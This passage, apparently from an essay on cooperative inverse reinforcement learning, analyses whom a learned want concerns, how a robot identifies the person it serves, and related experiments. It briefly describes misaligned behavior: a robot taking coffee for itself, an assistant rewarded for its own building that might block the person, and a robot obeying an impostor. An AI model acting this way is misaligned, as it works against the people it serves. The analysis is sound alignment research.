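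The philosopher Stephan Torre tried to show that abilities aren't enough. In his example, David's trousers catch fire, and Susan, standing nearby, has a wireless link to the part of his brain that controls movement, though she doesn't know it. "David stops, drops and rolls" is now in her inventory as well as his, and she has every reason to make it happen, yet she runs for the fire extinguisher. Torre concludes that she would have to believe the action was available to her. Cappelen and Dever reply that people often do things they don't believe they can do, like a runner who finishes an ultramarathon while convinced that she won't. They suggest that habit largely decides which abilities people use.

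### What the robot has to know

Cappelen and Dever also give the example of a robot called Robbie, which suits CIRL better than any of their human examples. Robbie's map of the world shows Robbie as just another object, labelled "R". To put a book on a table, the program finds the book closest to R, moves R to it and has R carry it to the table. This works even though nothing in the program stands for "I" and, according to Cappelen and Dever, there is no sense in which Robbie knows which object he is.

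This works because the engineers connected the program's commands to the same body that the map labels R. If someone swaps the labels of two such robots in a room, each will plan a route from the other's position and miss the book. The philosopher Ruth Millikan called a label connected to action in this way an *active self-name*, meaning a name for a person whom one knows how to move directly. She denied that this know-how has anything to do with indexicals.

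The skeptics are right that a robot can play its part without a first-person belief, if its designer has already supplied the value of i, which identifies the player it is. Cappelen and Dever offer a general way to remove first-person attitudes from a theory of action, by imagining a god who does whatever those attitudes were supposed to do. For a robot, the engineer can be that god. They also imagine an executive so absent-minded that he can't keep track of where anything is, and who gets a beer by saying "Beer!" and letting his assistants find one. This example shows that a person with good assistants can get by with very little self-location, but it is less useful for designing an assistant, which has to bring the beer to the right person.

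Whether a robot needs a *belief* about its role depends on how it is built. If a program runs in only one body, the wiring can fix its role. If the same program may run in several bodies, it must read its role from a setting or infer it from evidence, and an inference can be uncertain or wrong. A program that assigns probabilities to "I am H" and "I am R" has beliefs about centered worlds in Lewis's sense. Its designer can use these beliefs without settling the disagreement between Ninan and Magidor about what they imply for the theory of content.

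### A single planner for both players

The need for roles is especially clear in how Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute an optimal policy pair. Planning for two players who know different things is extremely hard in general. General algorithms for the standard model of such a team, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, take time that grows doubly exponentially. In CIRL, θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could use a result by Nayyar and colleagues to replace the two players with a single planner, the *coordinator*. The coordinator's problem is an ordinary partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP whose decision-maker can't see the whole state.

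The coordinator sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step:

1. It gives R an action, and gives H a rule that assigns an action to every possible value of θ.
2. H looks up her own θ in the rule and does what it prescribes, while R performs its action.
3. The coordinator sees what H did and rules out every value of θ for which the rule prescribed something else.

In Ana's kitchen, the rule might be "Point at the tin if you like coffee, and wait if you like tea." If Ana waits, the coordinator concludes that she likes tea, then tells the robot to brew some.

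The coordinator only has to track the current state and the probability of each value of θ. These probabilities are the same as the robot's own beliefs, so some optimal policy pair depends only on the current state and those beliefs. The hidden state space is no larger than in the original game, with one entry for each combination of a state and a value of θ, but the coordinator has more options to choose from. Ana has four actions and the robot three, which makes 12 combinations. With two possible drinks, Ana could receive any of 4² = 16 rules, so the coordinator has 16 × 3 = 48 options. With ten possible drinks, it has more than three million.

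The coordinator plans for H and R but is neither of them, so nothing in its problem corresponds to "I". But its plan has no effect until the players carry it out. It is as if the coordinator put its instructions in two envelopes marked "H" and "R". The instructions are provably optimal if each player opens the right envelope.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out a different limitation, which concerns coordination. Computing both policies with one planner assumes that somebody can program both actors to follow them, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality", since no one can program Ana. Suppose two policy pairs are equally good, one in which Ana brews the coffee and the robot fetches the cup, and one in which they swap jobs. Each player may choose its half of a different pair, so that both brew coffee and neither fetches the cup. This problem is separate from not knowing one's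 role, and solving either one doesn't solve the other. The bear game has only one best pair, so the players don't need to coordinate on a choice, but a player that doesn't know its role still can't tell which half of the pair to carry out.

### When the robot plays the human's part

In the bear game, a robot that plays the human's part curls up next to Ana. No ranger comes, and the reward is 6 instead of 10. On the grid, the same mistake would reduce the reward more. The robot would try to give a demonstration in the first half of the game, when it should be watching. In the second half, when the robot should steer, both players would do nothing, because that is the human's part.

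In the kitchen, the plan is for the robot to bring coffee and for Ana to drink it. A robot that follows Ana's half of the plan will try to drink the coffee. To an observer, this looks exactly like the coffee problem, in which the robot wants the coffee for itself. But this robot ranks outcomes as Ana does, with "H has the coffee" at the top, and mistakenly believes it is H. Telling each robot "You are R" would separate the two cases, because the mistaken robot would hand Ana the cup and the other would keep it.

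Simple imitation is a third way to produce the same behavior. A robot that does whatever Ana would do in each situation follows π_H, so it plays her role no matter how well it has learned to copy her or what reward function its designers intended.

In CIRL, H knows θ from the start by definition, so a robot that is unsure of its role can infer that it is R if it is uncertain about θ or remembers having had to learn it. Once the robot knows θ and has no record of learning it, its knowledge of the reward function is the same as the human's, so it can't use that knowledge to infer which player it is.

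## What watching a person reveals about whom their wants concern

Suppose a robot knows that it is R, has watched Ana make coffee every morning for a year, and can predict what she will do almost perfectly. In CIRL, the designers tell the robot in advance that the reward belongs to H, but they may not need to. If a year of watching Ana already shows that the coffee should go to her, the coffee problem comes only from too little data; otherwise, no amount of watching will solve it.

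### An argument that AIs would end up caring about AIs

Phil Goetz raised this issue in *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto*, a post about a short story in which people copy their values into AIs and some of those values refer to whoever holds them. Goetz's main example is people's concern for one another. Anyone who studies people will notice that when they worry about suffering or poverty, they nearly always mean human suffering and human poverty. Goetz sees three ways to read this:

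- *De re*: people care about humans, that particular species.
- *De dicto*: people care about whatever meets some criterion, and humans meet it.
- *De se*: people care about their own kind, the group each of them would call "us".

An AI that adopted the first concern would care about humans. If it adopted the second, it would work out the criterion and care about whatever meets it. In Goetz's story, the AIs meet it better than the humans do. If it adopted the third, it would care about AIs.

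Goetz then considers which reading a good reasoner would find most probable. On the *de re* reading, people could have cared about any species on Earth and happened to pick their own, which would be a large coincidence. On the *de dicto* reading, people may apply different criteria to different concerns and yet always arrive at humans, which would be a smaller coincidence. The *de se* reading needs no coincidence, and Goetz thinks evolutionary theory requires it. The *de se* reading is therefore the most probable, but it is also the most dangerous to copy.

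One commenter replied that this is "not an actual problem with inverse RL". An AI that watches a person called "human24" try to get a cookie will learn that human24 wants human24 to get a cookie, unless someone does special work to make it learn otherwise. The commenter granted that vaguer plans, in which an AI learns human values and then wants the same things, might run into trouble.

Goetz answered that "human24 gets a cookie" is an adequate goal only in a toy world. In the real world, whether to fetch the cookie depends on how healthy it is, how hungry the person is, and what else she wants, so the robot has to know *why* she wants it. Goetz also pointed out that people often want an AI to act as a human would, rather than to want some human to do something.

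The commenter then explained that IRL starts with a model of the world and of what the human can do, assumes that the human is roughly rational, and infers the human's desires in terms of that model. An AI can then pursue those desires using a separate model of what it can do itself. This supports the claim about cookies, but it also shows that the label "human24" was in the world model before the AI observed anything.

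Other versions of IRL, like the one Hadfield-Menell blamed for the coffee problem, have no such label. *Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2017) says that IRL algorithms require demonstrations from the learner's first-person point of view, and calls this somewhat unrealistic because people learn by watching others from the outside. A model of that kind needs special work to produce the reading "human24 gets a cookie". The commenter and Hadfield-Menell can both be right, because they describe different models.

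### Three hypotheses about a cookie

We can check what a robot can learn from the data in a simpler case than concern for a whole species. A robot watches Ana (H) around cookies and considers three hypotheses about what she wants. The first two rows of the table give Ana's behavior under each hypothesis, and the last two give the behavior of a robot that adopts the want as that hypothesis states it.

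| Situation | H gets the cookie | Whoever is hungry gets it | Whoever is evaluating gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is alone and hungry | Ana eats it | Ana eats it | Ana eats it |
| Ana is full and Ben is hungry | Ana keeps it | Ana gives it to Ben | Ana keeps it |
| The robot acts, and Ana is hungry | The robot gives it to Ana | The robot gives it to Ana | The robot keeps it |
| The robot acts, and only Ben is hungry | The robot gives it to Ana | The robot gives it to Ben | The robot keeps it |

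By Bayes' rule, data D changes the relative odds of two hypotheses A and B as follows:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

If the data are equally probable under A and B, the first factor on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. Suppose the robot starts with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for the three hypotheses, in the order of the table. The last is highest, as Goetz would expect. Ana, alone and hungry, eats the cookie, which has probability 0.9 under each hypothesis. Multiplying by 0.9 gives 0.18, 0.27 and 0.45, and dividing by their sum returns 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Repeating the same observation would not change these probabilities, however many times the robot made it.

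The robot can learn more by watching on a different afternoon, when Ana has just eaten, Ben is hungry, and Ana keeps the cookie. Suppose the first and third hypotheses give this a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. The probabilities of the three hypotheses then become about 0.27, 0.05 and 0.68. The robot has nearly ruled out "whoever is hungry gets it", but the odds between the other two are still 2 to 5.

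Those odds will never move as long as Ana knows who she is. When Ana makes a choice, she is the one evaluating, so u(w, i) and u(w, H) are equal in every world she could bring about, whatever the robot offers her and however it arranges the test. Asking her doesn't help either. Under both hypotheses she will say "I want the cookie" and be equally annoyed if the robot eats it.

Watching other people doesn't restore the balance, and may even favor Goetz's view. Imagine ten people, each of whom takes the cookie for himself or herself. A learner could explain this with ten labeled wants, one per person. But if it had assumed that each person was equally likely to want the cookie for any of the ten, independently of the others, the chance that all ten would want it for themselves would be 1 in 10¹⁰. The single rule "everyone wants it for themselves" predicts the pattern with certainty, so even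 if the learner had given that rule a prior probability of only one in a million, it would now be 10,000 times as probable as the ten separate labels. This calculation puts numbers on Goetz's coincidence argument, which works well as an account of what people are like.

A CIRL robot can be certain that Ana's want is first-person and still bring her the cookie, because its payoff is u(w, H) by definition. Keeping the cookie would take a further step, from describing a want to acting on it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists two purposes that Ng and Russell gave for inferring rewards. One is to model how humans and animals learn, and the other is to supply a reward function for building an agent that behaves successfully. For the first purpose, "H gets the cookie" and "whoever is evaluating gets it" are equally good models of Ana. The difference matters only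 for the second, where it changes the robot's goal, and no fact about Ana determines that goal.

The labeled reading is not always the one a designer should choose. Engineers have inferred reward functions from expert drivers and used them to guide self-driving cars on unfamiliar roads. A human driver wants to keep *her* car in its lane. A self-driving car that took this as a want about the demonstrator would try to keep her car in its lane and ignore its own steering. The designer wants the self-driving car to apply the goal to itself, which would be a mistake with coffee. Goetz's remark that people often want an AI to act as a human would is right about such cases. "I" should refer to the machine when it takes over a person's job, but to the person when the machine works for her.

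### Where the designer decides

Most designers choose features and a prior over how much each feature matters, rather than listing possible readings of a want and assigning each a probability. Features are the aspects of a state that the reward may depend on. The choice of features and prior can determine whom a want concerns without anyone noticing.

In a simple example, the reward has two features, "H has the cookie" and "R has the cookie", with weights w_H and w_R. Before any data, each weight is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1. While the robot is in another room, Ana takes a cookie and gives up nothing to get it. If she is perfectly rational, w_H must be positive, so its mean rises from 0 to 0.5. Her choice gives no evidence about w_R, so its mean stays at 0. If the robot will get no more evidence, it does best by acting on the means, as in the office supplies game, so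 it gives the cookie to Ana.

The same behavior from Ana leads to a different result if the designer replaces the two features with one, "the cookie is in the hand of whoever is acting". The mean of that feature's weight rises to 0.5, and the robot takes the cookie for itself on its turn. If the designer instead keeps the original two features but assumes that w_R equals w_H, on the theory that what is good for one agent is good for another, the same behavior raises both means to 0.5. The robot is then indifferent between giving Ana the cookie and keeping it.

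Goetz's demand for the reason behind a want is also largely a demand about which features the robot records. Say Ana eats a cookie at four o'clock every day because she is hungry by then. A robot whose features record only the time and who has the cookie will bring one at four even after a late lunch. If the features also record how hungry Ana is, and the robot has seen her skip the cookie after late lunches, it will know not to bring one then. Both robots still serve Ana. "Ana's hunger goes away" is a better goal than "Ana gets a cookie", and it also contains a label. Goetz is right that a bare label is a poor guide to new situations, but the solution is a more detailed labeled goal, which the robot can have without putting itself in Ana's place.

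Goetz has a deeper worry about labels, which is that they cut values off from their justification. People's concern for humans hangs together because it all comes from concern for "us". Replace every "us" with "humans", and what remains is a list of unexplained attachments that happen to point at the same species. Goetz suspects that an AI with such a list would hold its values rigidly, like a zealot, since it couldn't reconsider them in the light of reasons it no longer had. (Oddly, this leads Goetz to think that IRL may be the only method with a chance of working, since some learning process would have to adjust the copy until it behaved like the original.)

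The objection applies better to an AI meant to *hold* human values than to one that works for somebody. A CIRL robot gets Ana a cookie because she wants one. It can also represent her reasons, as facts about her that explain what she will want next. Goetz doubts that a coherent agent could understand human values well enough to promote them while keeping them separate from its own, especially if it disagreed with them. But a CIRL robot has no values of its own that could conflict with Ana's, and it can believe that she hates olives without hating them itself. The doubt is more serious for an AI that gets its values by adopting people's attitudes wholesale, as the commenter conceded from the start.

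### Experiments in which the reward leaves the person out

Researchers have built robots that learn rewards from behavior and act on them with some success. These experiments could in principle show how a learner handles a person's wants about themselves, but most give the person a goal that isn't about anyone.

In the 2016 paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their ideas on the grid where the human steers for the first half of the game and the robot for the second. The reward for a square depended on its distance from several points whose locations both players knew, and θ gave the weight of each point, between −1 and 1. The question was whether a demonstrator should simply collect as much reward as possible (an *expert* demonstration) or choose a path that would teach the robot more (an *instructive* one). The instructive demonstrator picked the path τ with the highest value of

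φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward collected along the path. In the second, φ(τ) measures how much of each feature the path contains, and φ_θ is how much the robot would expect from someone with the true θ. The number η sets how much reward the demonstrator will give up to match that expectation. In one example, the map had two areas of high reward. The instructive demonstrator visited both, while the expert went straight to the better one and stayed there, so the robot learned little from the expert about the rest of the map.

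The study compared the two kinds of demonstration on 500 randomly drawn values of θ, with either 3 or 10 features, using simulated demonstrators instead of people. The main measure was regret, the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate instead of the true θ. Two other measures compared the estimate with the truth more directly. Instructive demonstrations did better on all three, and the differences were very unlikely to be due to chance (F > 962 and p < 0.0001 in each case). On the two direct measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10. Regret was lowest when the robot expected a demonstrator who was good but not perfect. The robot learns nothing from behavior it assumes is random, and it can't distinguish among the many rewards that share a best path if it assumes the demonstrator is perfect.

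The reward in this study depends on where the robot is, not on anything about the human, who demonstrates by steering the robot. Because there is only one body on the grid, "reach the bright square" means moving the same body to the same square whoever is in control. The demonstrations are therefore already seen from the learner's own position, the form that *Third-Person Imitation Learning* describes, and the robot doesn't have to work out whether the goal applies to itself or to the human.

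Real people complicate the comparison between experts and teachers. In *Showing versus Doing*, an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, participants crossed a grid of colored tiles to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colors was either safe or lost the participant 2 points, giving eight possible reward functions. Some participants just played. Others knew that a learner would see their path and that they would earn the learner's points as well as their own, and they tended to visit more of the safe colors and to loop over them repeatedly. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) used data from 60 participants to compare a literal robot, which assumes people are just playing, with one that assumes they are teaching. Even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot inferred the reward function at least as well as the other, though the difference in that condition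 was not significant. When people weren't trying to teach, the robot that assumed teaching did worst. One likely reason is that people differ in how much they teach, which hurts a robot that relies on it. The reward here depends on tile colors, so it too makes no reference to the person.

The Minecraft assistant in *AssistanceZero* had far more possible goals to consider. A standard learning algorithm, PPO, failed almost completely. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lowered its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues separated prediction from action. Their network predicts both the finished house and the person's next move, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions before acting. In simulation, it built 27% of the house itself.

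They then tried it with people. Each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the new assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. Participants rated helpfulness on a five-point scale:

| Helper | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Assistant trained by imitation | 1.7 |
| Assistant trained on the assistance game | 3.1 |
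| Human expert | 4.0 |

Participants placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with the game-trained assistant than when they worked alone. Several were impressed that the assistant learned from corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the person broke one block, it would break the others.

This assistant, too, was inferring a pattern of blocks, not a want about the player. But in one of the failed attempts with PPO, the reward did depend on which player acted. To make the signal less noisy, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed or broke itself. That raised its share of the house from about 2% to 3.5%, but they warned that it could be dangerous, since the assistant might stop the person from building in order to do the building itself. The pattern of blocks, θ, was the same as before, but adding "by me" to the assistant's reward was enough to put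 it in competition with the person it was helping.

### Can a better teacher break the tie?

Breaking the tie between the two cookie hypotheses might seem to require only that Ana cooperate more. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that teaching can separate goals that ordinary behavior leaves ambiguous, sometimes in a single move, so their method is worth trying here.

They begin with a general limit on a robot that assumes the person is working alone. Suppose it gives the true goal a prior probability b and one alternative 1 − b. Of the person's possible actions, k are best for the true goal and m are best for the alternative, and the k are among the m. When the robot sees a perfectly rational person take one of the k, its belief in the true goal becomes

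mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

With k = 1 and m = 2, the expression becomes 2b/(1 + b), as in the block game where a side block suited both shapes. If the same actions are best for both goals, k = m and the expression reduces to b, so the robot learns nothing. This happens with the first block in that game, because every shape starts with a block and the person doesn't care where it goes.

Teaching overcomes the limit because the robot is imperfect. Suppose b = ¼, and the person knows that the robot takes her literally and sometimes errs, choosing each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its expected reward. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. If she wants the second shape, a side block and a top block are equally good in themselves, but a top block leaves the robot certain of her goal, while a side block leaves it fairly unsure and therefore more likely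 to err. The top block is worth about 1.76 to her and the side block about 1.20, so she prefers the top. If she wants the first shape, the side block is worth 0.80 and the top block −0.24, so she prefers the side. Because the best block is different for each goal, a robot that follows this reasoning can infer her goal from one block.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this pair of strategies is optimal whenever each goal has its own set of best actions and the person loses nothing by using them. An algorithm can check these conditions and find the signals in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. Their tests were calculations, without human participants. They acknowledge evidence that robots which expect teaching are fragile, but answer that such a robot is at least more responsive to what the person does. That is a fair point about control,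 but it doesn't show that untrained people would send the right signals.

The reward in the block game depends on the finished shape and not on the person. Teaching distinguished the shapes because the same pair of blocks was worth different amounts to the person depending on which shape she wanted. In the cookie example, however, "H gets the cookie" and "whoever is evaluating gets the cookie" give Ana the same value for every outcome, including every mistake the robot might make. She would therefore teach both in the same way, so her teaching can't distinguish them.

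### Working out who a want is for

None of these robots had to work out whom a want concerned. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, come closer. They study agents whose behavior mixes what they want for themselves with concern for others, and ask whether an observer can pull the two apart. In a group of n agents, agent i acts on the reward

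R_i = r_i + (λ_i / (n − 1)) × (the sum of the other agents' r).

Here r_i is the agent's *intrinsic* reward, and λ_i is its altruism. An agent with λ_i = 0 is indifferent to the other agents, one with λ_i = 1 gives their average reward as much weight as its own, and one with a negative λ_i wants them to do badly.

Suppose Ana will go to some trouble, worth 0.5 to her, to pass Ben a plate that he values at 1. She may enjoy passing plates (r = 0.5, λ = 0), or she may care about Ben (r = 0, λ = 0.5). Watching the two of them for longer doesn't show which explanation is right. But if Cara has no use for plates, and Ana won't bother to pass one to her, then enjoyment of passing plates doesn't explain Ana's behavior. The observer also has to know how much Ben and Cara value plates, which it can learn by watching them with different partners. More generally, Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that if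 an observer sees every agent in two groups, and the groups differ enough in how the other agents' behavior affects what happens next, it can determine each λ exactly and each r up to a constant.

They tested this in a simulated kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked each shift. One chef got a reward for delivering dishes, one for cooking, and one for both, and all three were slightly spiteful or at best indifferent. The learning algorithm saw 1,000 recorded shifts, either all from one pair or divided among the three possible pairs. On a scale where random guessing scores 1, its errors were:

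| Shifts observed | Error in altruism | Error in intrinsic reward |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of chefs | 0.076 | 0.225 |
| All three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 |

Villin and Dimitrakakis then replaced one chef with an AI whose altruism they could adjust. When the AI used estimates from all three pairs, making it more altruistic left the remaining chef better off. With estimates from an existing method that hadn't separated the two kinds of reward, more altruism didn't help and sometimes left the chef worse off, because the AI was wrong about what the chef wanted.

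In this experiment the rewards do refer to the agents, since each r belongs to a numbered chef and depends on what that chef does. But the designers gave the algorithm those numbers, and it had to infer only how much each chef cared about the others. Changing who is with Ana in the same way would help to separate "H gets the cookie" from "whoever is hungry gets it", but "whoever is evaluating gets it" predicts the same behavior from her as "H gets the cookie" no matter who is with her. When the AI replaced a chef, the designers gave it that chef's intrinsic reward to pursue as its own, plus a weighted share of its partner's. An assistant in a CIRL game would have received only the partner's reward.

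People seem to attach wants to particular individuals from very early on. In *Do Great Minds Prefer Alike?*, 13-month-old infants watched an actor repeatedly choose one object over another. When the objects later changed color and position, the infants looked longer if the actor picked the previously ignored object, which suggests that they expected the preference to carry over. They showed no such expectation about a new actor. Their behavior fits the commenter's "human24 gets a cookie" better than a rule about everyone, though infants, unlike IRL algorithms, start with the benefit of evolution and a year of family life.

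A learner can also start from its own experience. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), an agent fits a reward model to that experience and uses it to judge what happens to someone else, without inferring the other's wants from behavior. Such an agent would value Ana's getting a cookie by what cookies have been worth to it. In the notation of centered utility, it correctly evaluates the outcome from Ana's position, but it uses its own tastes to do so. The robot in the coffee problem makes the opposite mistake by using Ana's tastes but its own position. Ana's behavior could reveal the self-referenced agent's mistake, since she may turn down the cookie, but it can't reveal that the coffee robot is using the wrong position.

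## How the robot picks out the person it serves

A robot can't tell from Ana's behavior whose position it should evaluate her wants from, so the designer has to write the label H into the reward function. To bring Ana coffee, the robot also has to connect H to one of the people in the kitchen, and the definition of CIRL assumes that it has already done so.

### What the label takes for granted

Three parts of the reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) refer to H: the facts about her in s, her action a_H, and her reward parameter θ. These all concern one real person only if four assumptions hold:

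- **One principal exists.** Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the game a single human, and mention a robot that serves a group with competing objectives only as a possible extension.
- **The robot knows who she is.** It can find her in the state, so it knows which of several hands should end up holding the cup.
- **The actions it observes are hers.** The robot sees a_H at each step with the label already attached, and never has to work out who pressed the button.
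- **The assignment doesn't change.** The same person is H from the first step to the last.

An experimenter can easily satisfy all four. When the Minecraft assistant helped someone build a house, there were only two players, so any block the assistant hadn't placed was the person's. They are harder to satisfy in Ana's kitchen, where Ben may answer the robot's question, a guest may help herself from the pot, and Ana may sell the robot next year.

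### Source and beneficiary

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell bases the whole approach on three principles: the machine's only objective is to realize human preferences, it is initially uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior. As worded, these principles allow the human whose preferences count to differ from the human whose behavior is evidence, but CIRL requires them to be the same. H is both the *source*, whose behavior the robot treats as evidence, and the *beneficiary*, whose reward it tries to increase.

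Even in CIRL, the human can stop providing information before the robot has finished serving her. In the office supplies game, her actions have no effect after the first move. When the robot makes its 90 staples, they are still for her, so it has to remember whom it is working for even though she is doing nothing that could identify her.

In ordinary life the source and the beneficiary are often different people. Suppose Ana asks the robot for warm milk for her baby. A designer could model Ana as both source and beneficiary, with a *de re* want that the baby have milk, in which case CIRL needs no change. Or the designer could model the baby as the beneficiary and Ana as a witness to what the baby wants. The robot warms the milk under either model. If the baby then pushes the milk away and reaches for the water, a robot that serves the baby has better evidence than Ana's request, but for a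 robot that serves Ana, the baby's reaction matters only if it would change what Ana wants for the baby.

The person operating a robot may not be the person it serves. Say Ana can't speak after a stroke, and her carer, Ben, presses the robot's buttons for her. He orders dinner at five every day because his shift ends at six, but the robot concludes that Ana likes to eat early. Its mistake is to interpret Ben's action as if Ana had chosen it. When Ben acts for her, the probability of each action depends on how much he knows about her wants and how much weight he gives them against his own. If he knew nothing about them, or didn't care, the robot could learn nothing about Ana from what he did.

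Now suppose Ana has recovered and gone back to work, and Ben, her office assistant, tells her robot to order her lunch. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper about always-present AI assistants, distinguishes the parties involved. Ben is the *delegator*, who assigns the task. Ana is the *principal*, the party on whose behalf the agent acts and to whom it answers. Ferreira also calls the principal the *user* when the principal is an individual. The *owner* keeps the agent running and can shut it down, and might be a company that leases robots to offices. With a personal assistant, one person is usually principal, user and delegator, but in a chain of delegation, whoever hands over a subtask may not be the principal. In CIRL, H is principal, user and delegator, and the game has no owner.

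Designers may also want to separate the people a robot learns from and the people it serves. Conitzer (2019) points out in *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* that self-driving cars could put their own occupants first when making decisions and still share all their data. If that data included how people like to be driven, each car would learn from thousands of people but serve only its occupants.

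A robot therefore has to identify two people, the source and the beneficiary, and it may use different equipment for each. It brings the wrong drink if it mistakes the source, and gives the drink to the wrong person if it mistakes the beneficiary. If its microphone identifies the speaker correctly 90% of the time, its camera finds the right hand 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, the robot gets both right only 81% of the time.

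### A request for tea

Mistakes about the source can be large even when the robot's reasoning is otherwise perfect. Suppose Ana is the principal, and the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that she wants tea and 0.8 that she wants coffee. Somebody asks for tea through a speaker that Ana shares with Ben. From the sound alone, the robot gives a probability of 0.6 that the voice is Ana's and 0.4 that it is Ben's. Ana asks for whatever she wants, and Ben always asks for tea. Before the robot takes the words into account, there are four possibilities:

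| | Ana is speaking | Ben is speaking |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana wants tea** | 0.12 (asks for tea) | 0.08 (asks for tea) |
| **Ana wants coffee** | 0.48 (asks for coffee) | 0.32 (asks for tea) |

The request rules out the cell with 0.48. The other three add up to 0.52, and Ana wants tea in two of them, so the probability that she wants tea is now

(0.12 + 0.08) / 0.52 = 0.2 / 0.52 ≈ 0.38.

A robot that treats every speaker as H ignores the column for Ben and becomes certain that Ana wants tea. A designer who simply connects the speaker to the a_H slot in a CIRL program will get this robot.

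The words are also evidence about who is speaking. Ana seldom wants tea, so a request for tea lowers the probability that the voice is hers from 0.6 to 0.12/0.52, or about 0.23.

Suppose again that the reward is 10 if Ana gets the drink she wants and 0 otherwise. The careful robot still brings coffee, for an expected reward of about 6.2. The other robot brings tea and expects 10, but by the careful robot's probabilities, tea has an expected reward of only 3.8. The other robot also expects to gain nothing by checking, because it is already certain that Ana wants tea. The careful robot would gain about 2.3 by learning who spoke, and 3.8 by learning directly what Ana wants, so it should ask unless asking is a great nuisance.

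It doesn't need perfect voice recognition. If v is the probability that the voice is Ana's, the probability that she wants tea after the request is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − v)),

which passes ½ at v = 0.75. Above that, the robot should bring tea.

To learn from repeated requests, the robot needs to know how its errors about who is asking are connected from one request to the next, which depends on the household and not on Ana's tastes. If Ana and Ben take turns at random, with the same probabilities each day, a second request for tea raises the probability that Ana wants tea to 0.61 and a third raises it to 0.80, because if Ana wanted coffee, she would probably have asked for it by then. If one of them always uses the speaker and the robot doesn't know which, the probability stays at 0.38 even after a hundred requests.

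The theorem that makes CIRL tractable also doesn't apply when somebody else might be speaking. It lets a single planner work for both players, but it assumes that θ is Ana's only private information. Here she also knows whether each message over the speaker came from her, so she gains new private information with every message. A designer could still look for a good approximate plan.

### A name, a role or a relation

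So far the robot has known that H is Ana and has been unsure only whether the voice was hers. But the designer first has to specify who H is, and could do so by name ("Ana"), by role ("whoever holds this account") or by relation to the robot ("the person I serve", where "I" is the robot). These correspond to *de re*, *de dicto* and *de se* wants, respectively.

The three labels refer to the same person as long as Ana owns the robot and nobody else touches it. The table shows who each label refers to when those circumstances change.

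| Label | An impostor uses Ana's password | Ana hands the robot over to Ben | Ana dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ana" | H is still Ana, though the robot may be fooled | H is still Ana until someone changes the label | H is still Ana |
| "Whoever holds this account" | Depends on whether a thief "holds" an account | Ben becomes H when he gets the account | Nobody is H until the account passes to someone |
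| "The person I serve" | The impostor becomes H, if serving means acting on someone's requests | Ben becomes H when the robot starts serving him | Nobody is H until the robot serves someone else |

A robot whose goal names Ana can be mistaken about who is giving it orders. This is useful because the robot loses reward by serving a thief, so it has a reason to check. If its goal instead refers to "the person I serve", and that means whoever's requests it acts on, then anyone it obeys counts as the right person and it has nothing to check. To prevent this, the designer has to define the relation by something other than the robot's own conduct, such as a record of whom its owner assigned it to. A role such as "the person who holds this account" has the same weakness if "holds" means "is logged in to", but not if it means "has a right to".

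A name works worst as a label when the robot changes hands. If the robot's goal names Ana, it will keep taking Ben's coffee to her after he buys it. A role, such as "whoever holds this account", passes to the next person without anyone editing the program, and Ferreira's definition of a principal explicitly allows for a role as well as a person or an organization. But the robot's probability of 0.8 for coffee was about Ana, and if it keeps that number for the role, it will apply her tastes to Ben. Because θ changes whenever the holder of the role does, the robot has to store what it knows under the person's name even if its goal mentions only the role.

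After Ana dies, "Ana has coffee" can't come true again, but some of her wants weren't about herself. She may have wanted the garden watered and her nephew's school fees paid. A robot that identifies its principal by Ana's name could keep doing both, perhaps for decades, and a designer would have to decide whether it should. If the robot identifies its principal by a role or a relation instead, it may have no principal for a while, and the reward function is then undefined for every outcome.

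Ferreira's classification can describe that gap. A delegated agent acts under a *mandate*, an authorization that the principal can revoke. An agent is *autonomous* if nobody holds a mandate over it, even if its goals came from someone else. So if Ana's mandate ends with her life and nobody takes it over, her coffee robot becomes an autonomous agent without any change to its program. Its owner is then responsible for it and can shut it down. That is a sensible safeguard, but the basic assistance game doesn't include such an owner.

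**The robot's own "I".** "The person I serve has coffee" has a further peculiarity, which is that it is a first-person goal. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a robot, both robots run the same program, and one cup is left. Each robot wants the person it serves to have the cup, so they compete for it. Using the notation for centered utility, and writing P(i) for the person whom robot i serves, the value of a world w is

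u(w, P(i)),

which depends on i. Replacing Ana's "I" with H removed the evaluator from the reward, and defining H as "the person I serve" brings it back, now as the robot. Two robots with the goal "Ana has coffee" would never compete in this way.

Buyers may want a robot that favors the person it serves. Conitzer notes that a car's owner may expect it to put her safety ahead of other people's, and cites an argument by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan that few people would buy a car that didn't put its occupants first. But with a relational label such as "the person I serve", a robot has to know which robot it is before it can tell a good outcome from a bad one. In the bear game, a robot could tell them apart without knowing its role.

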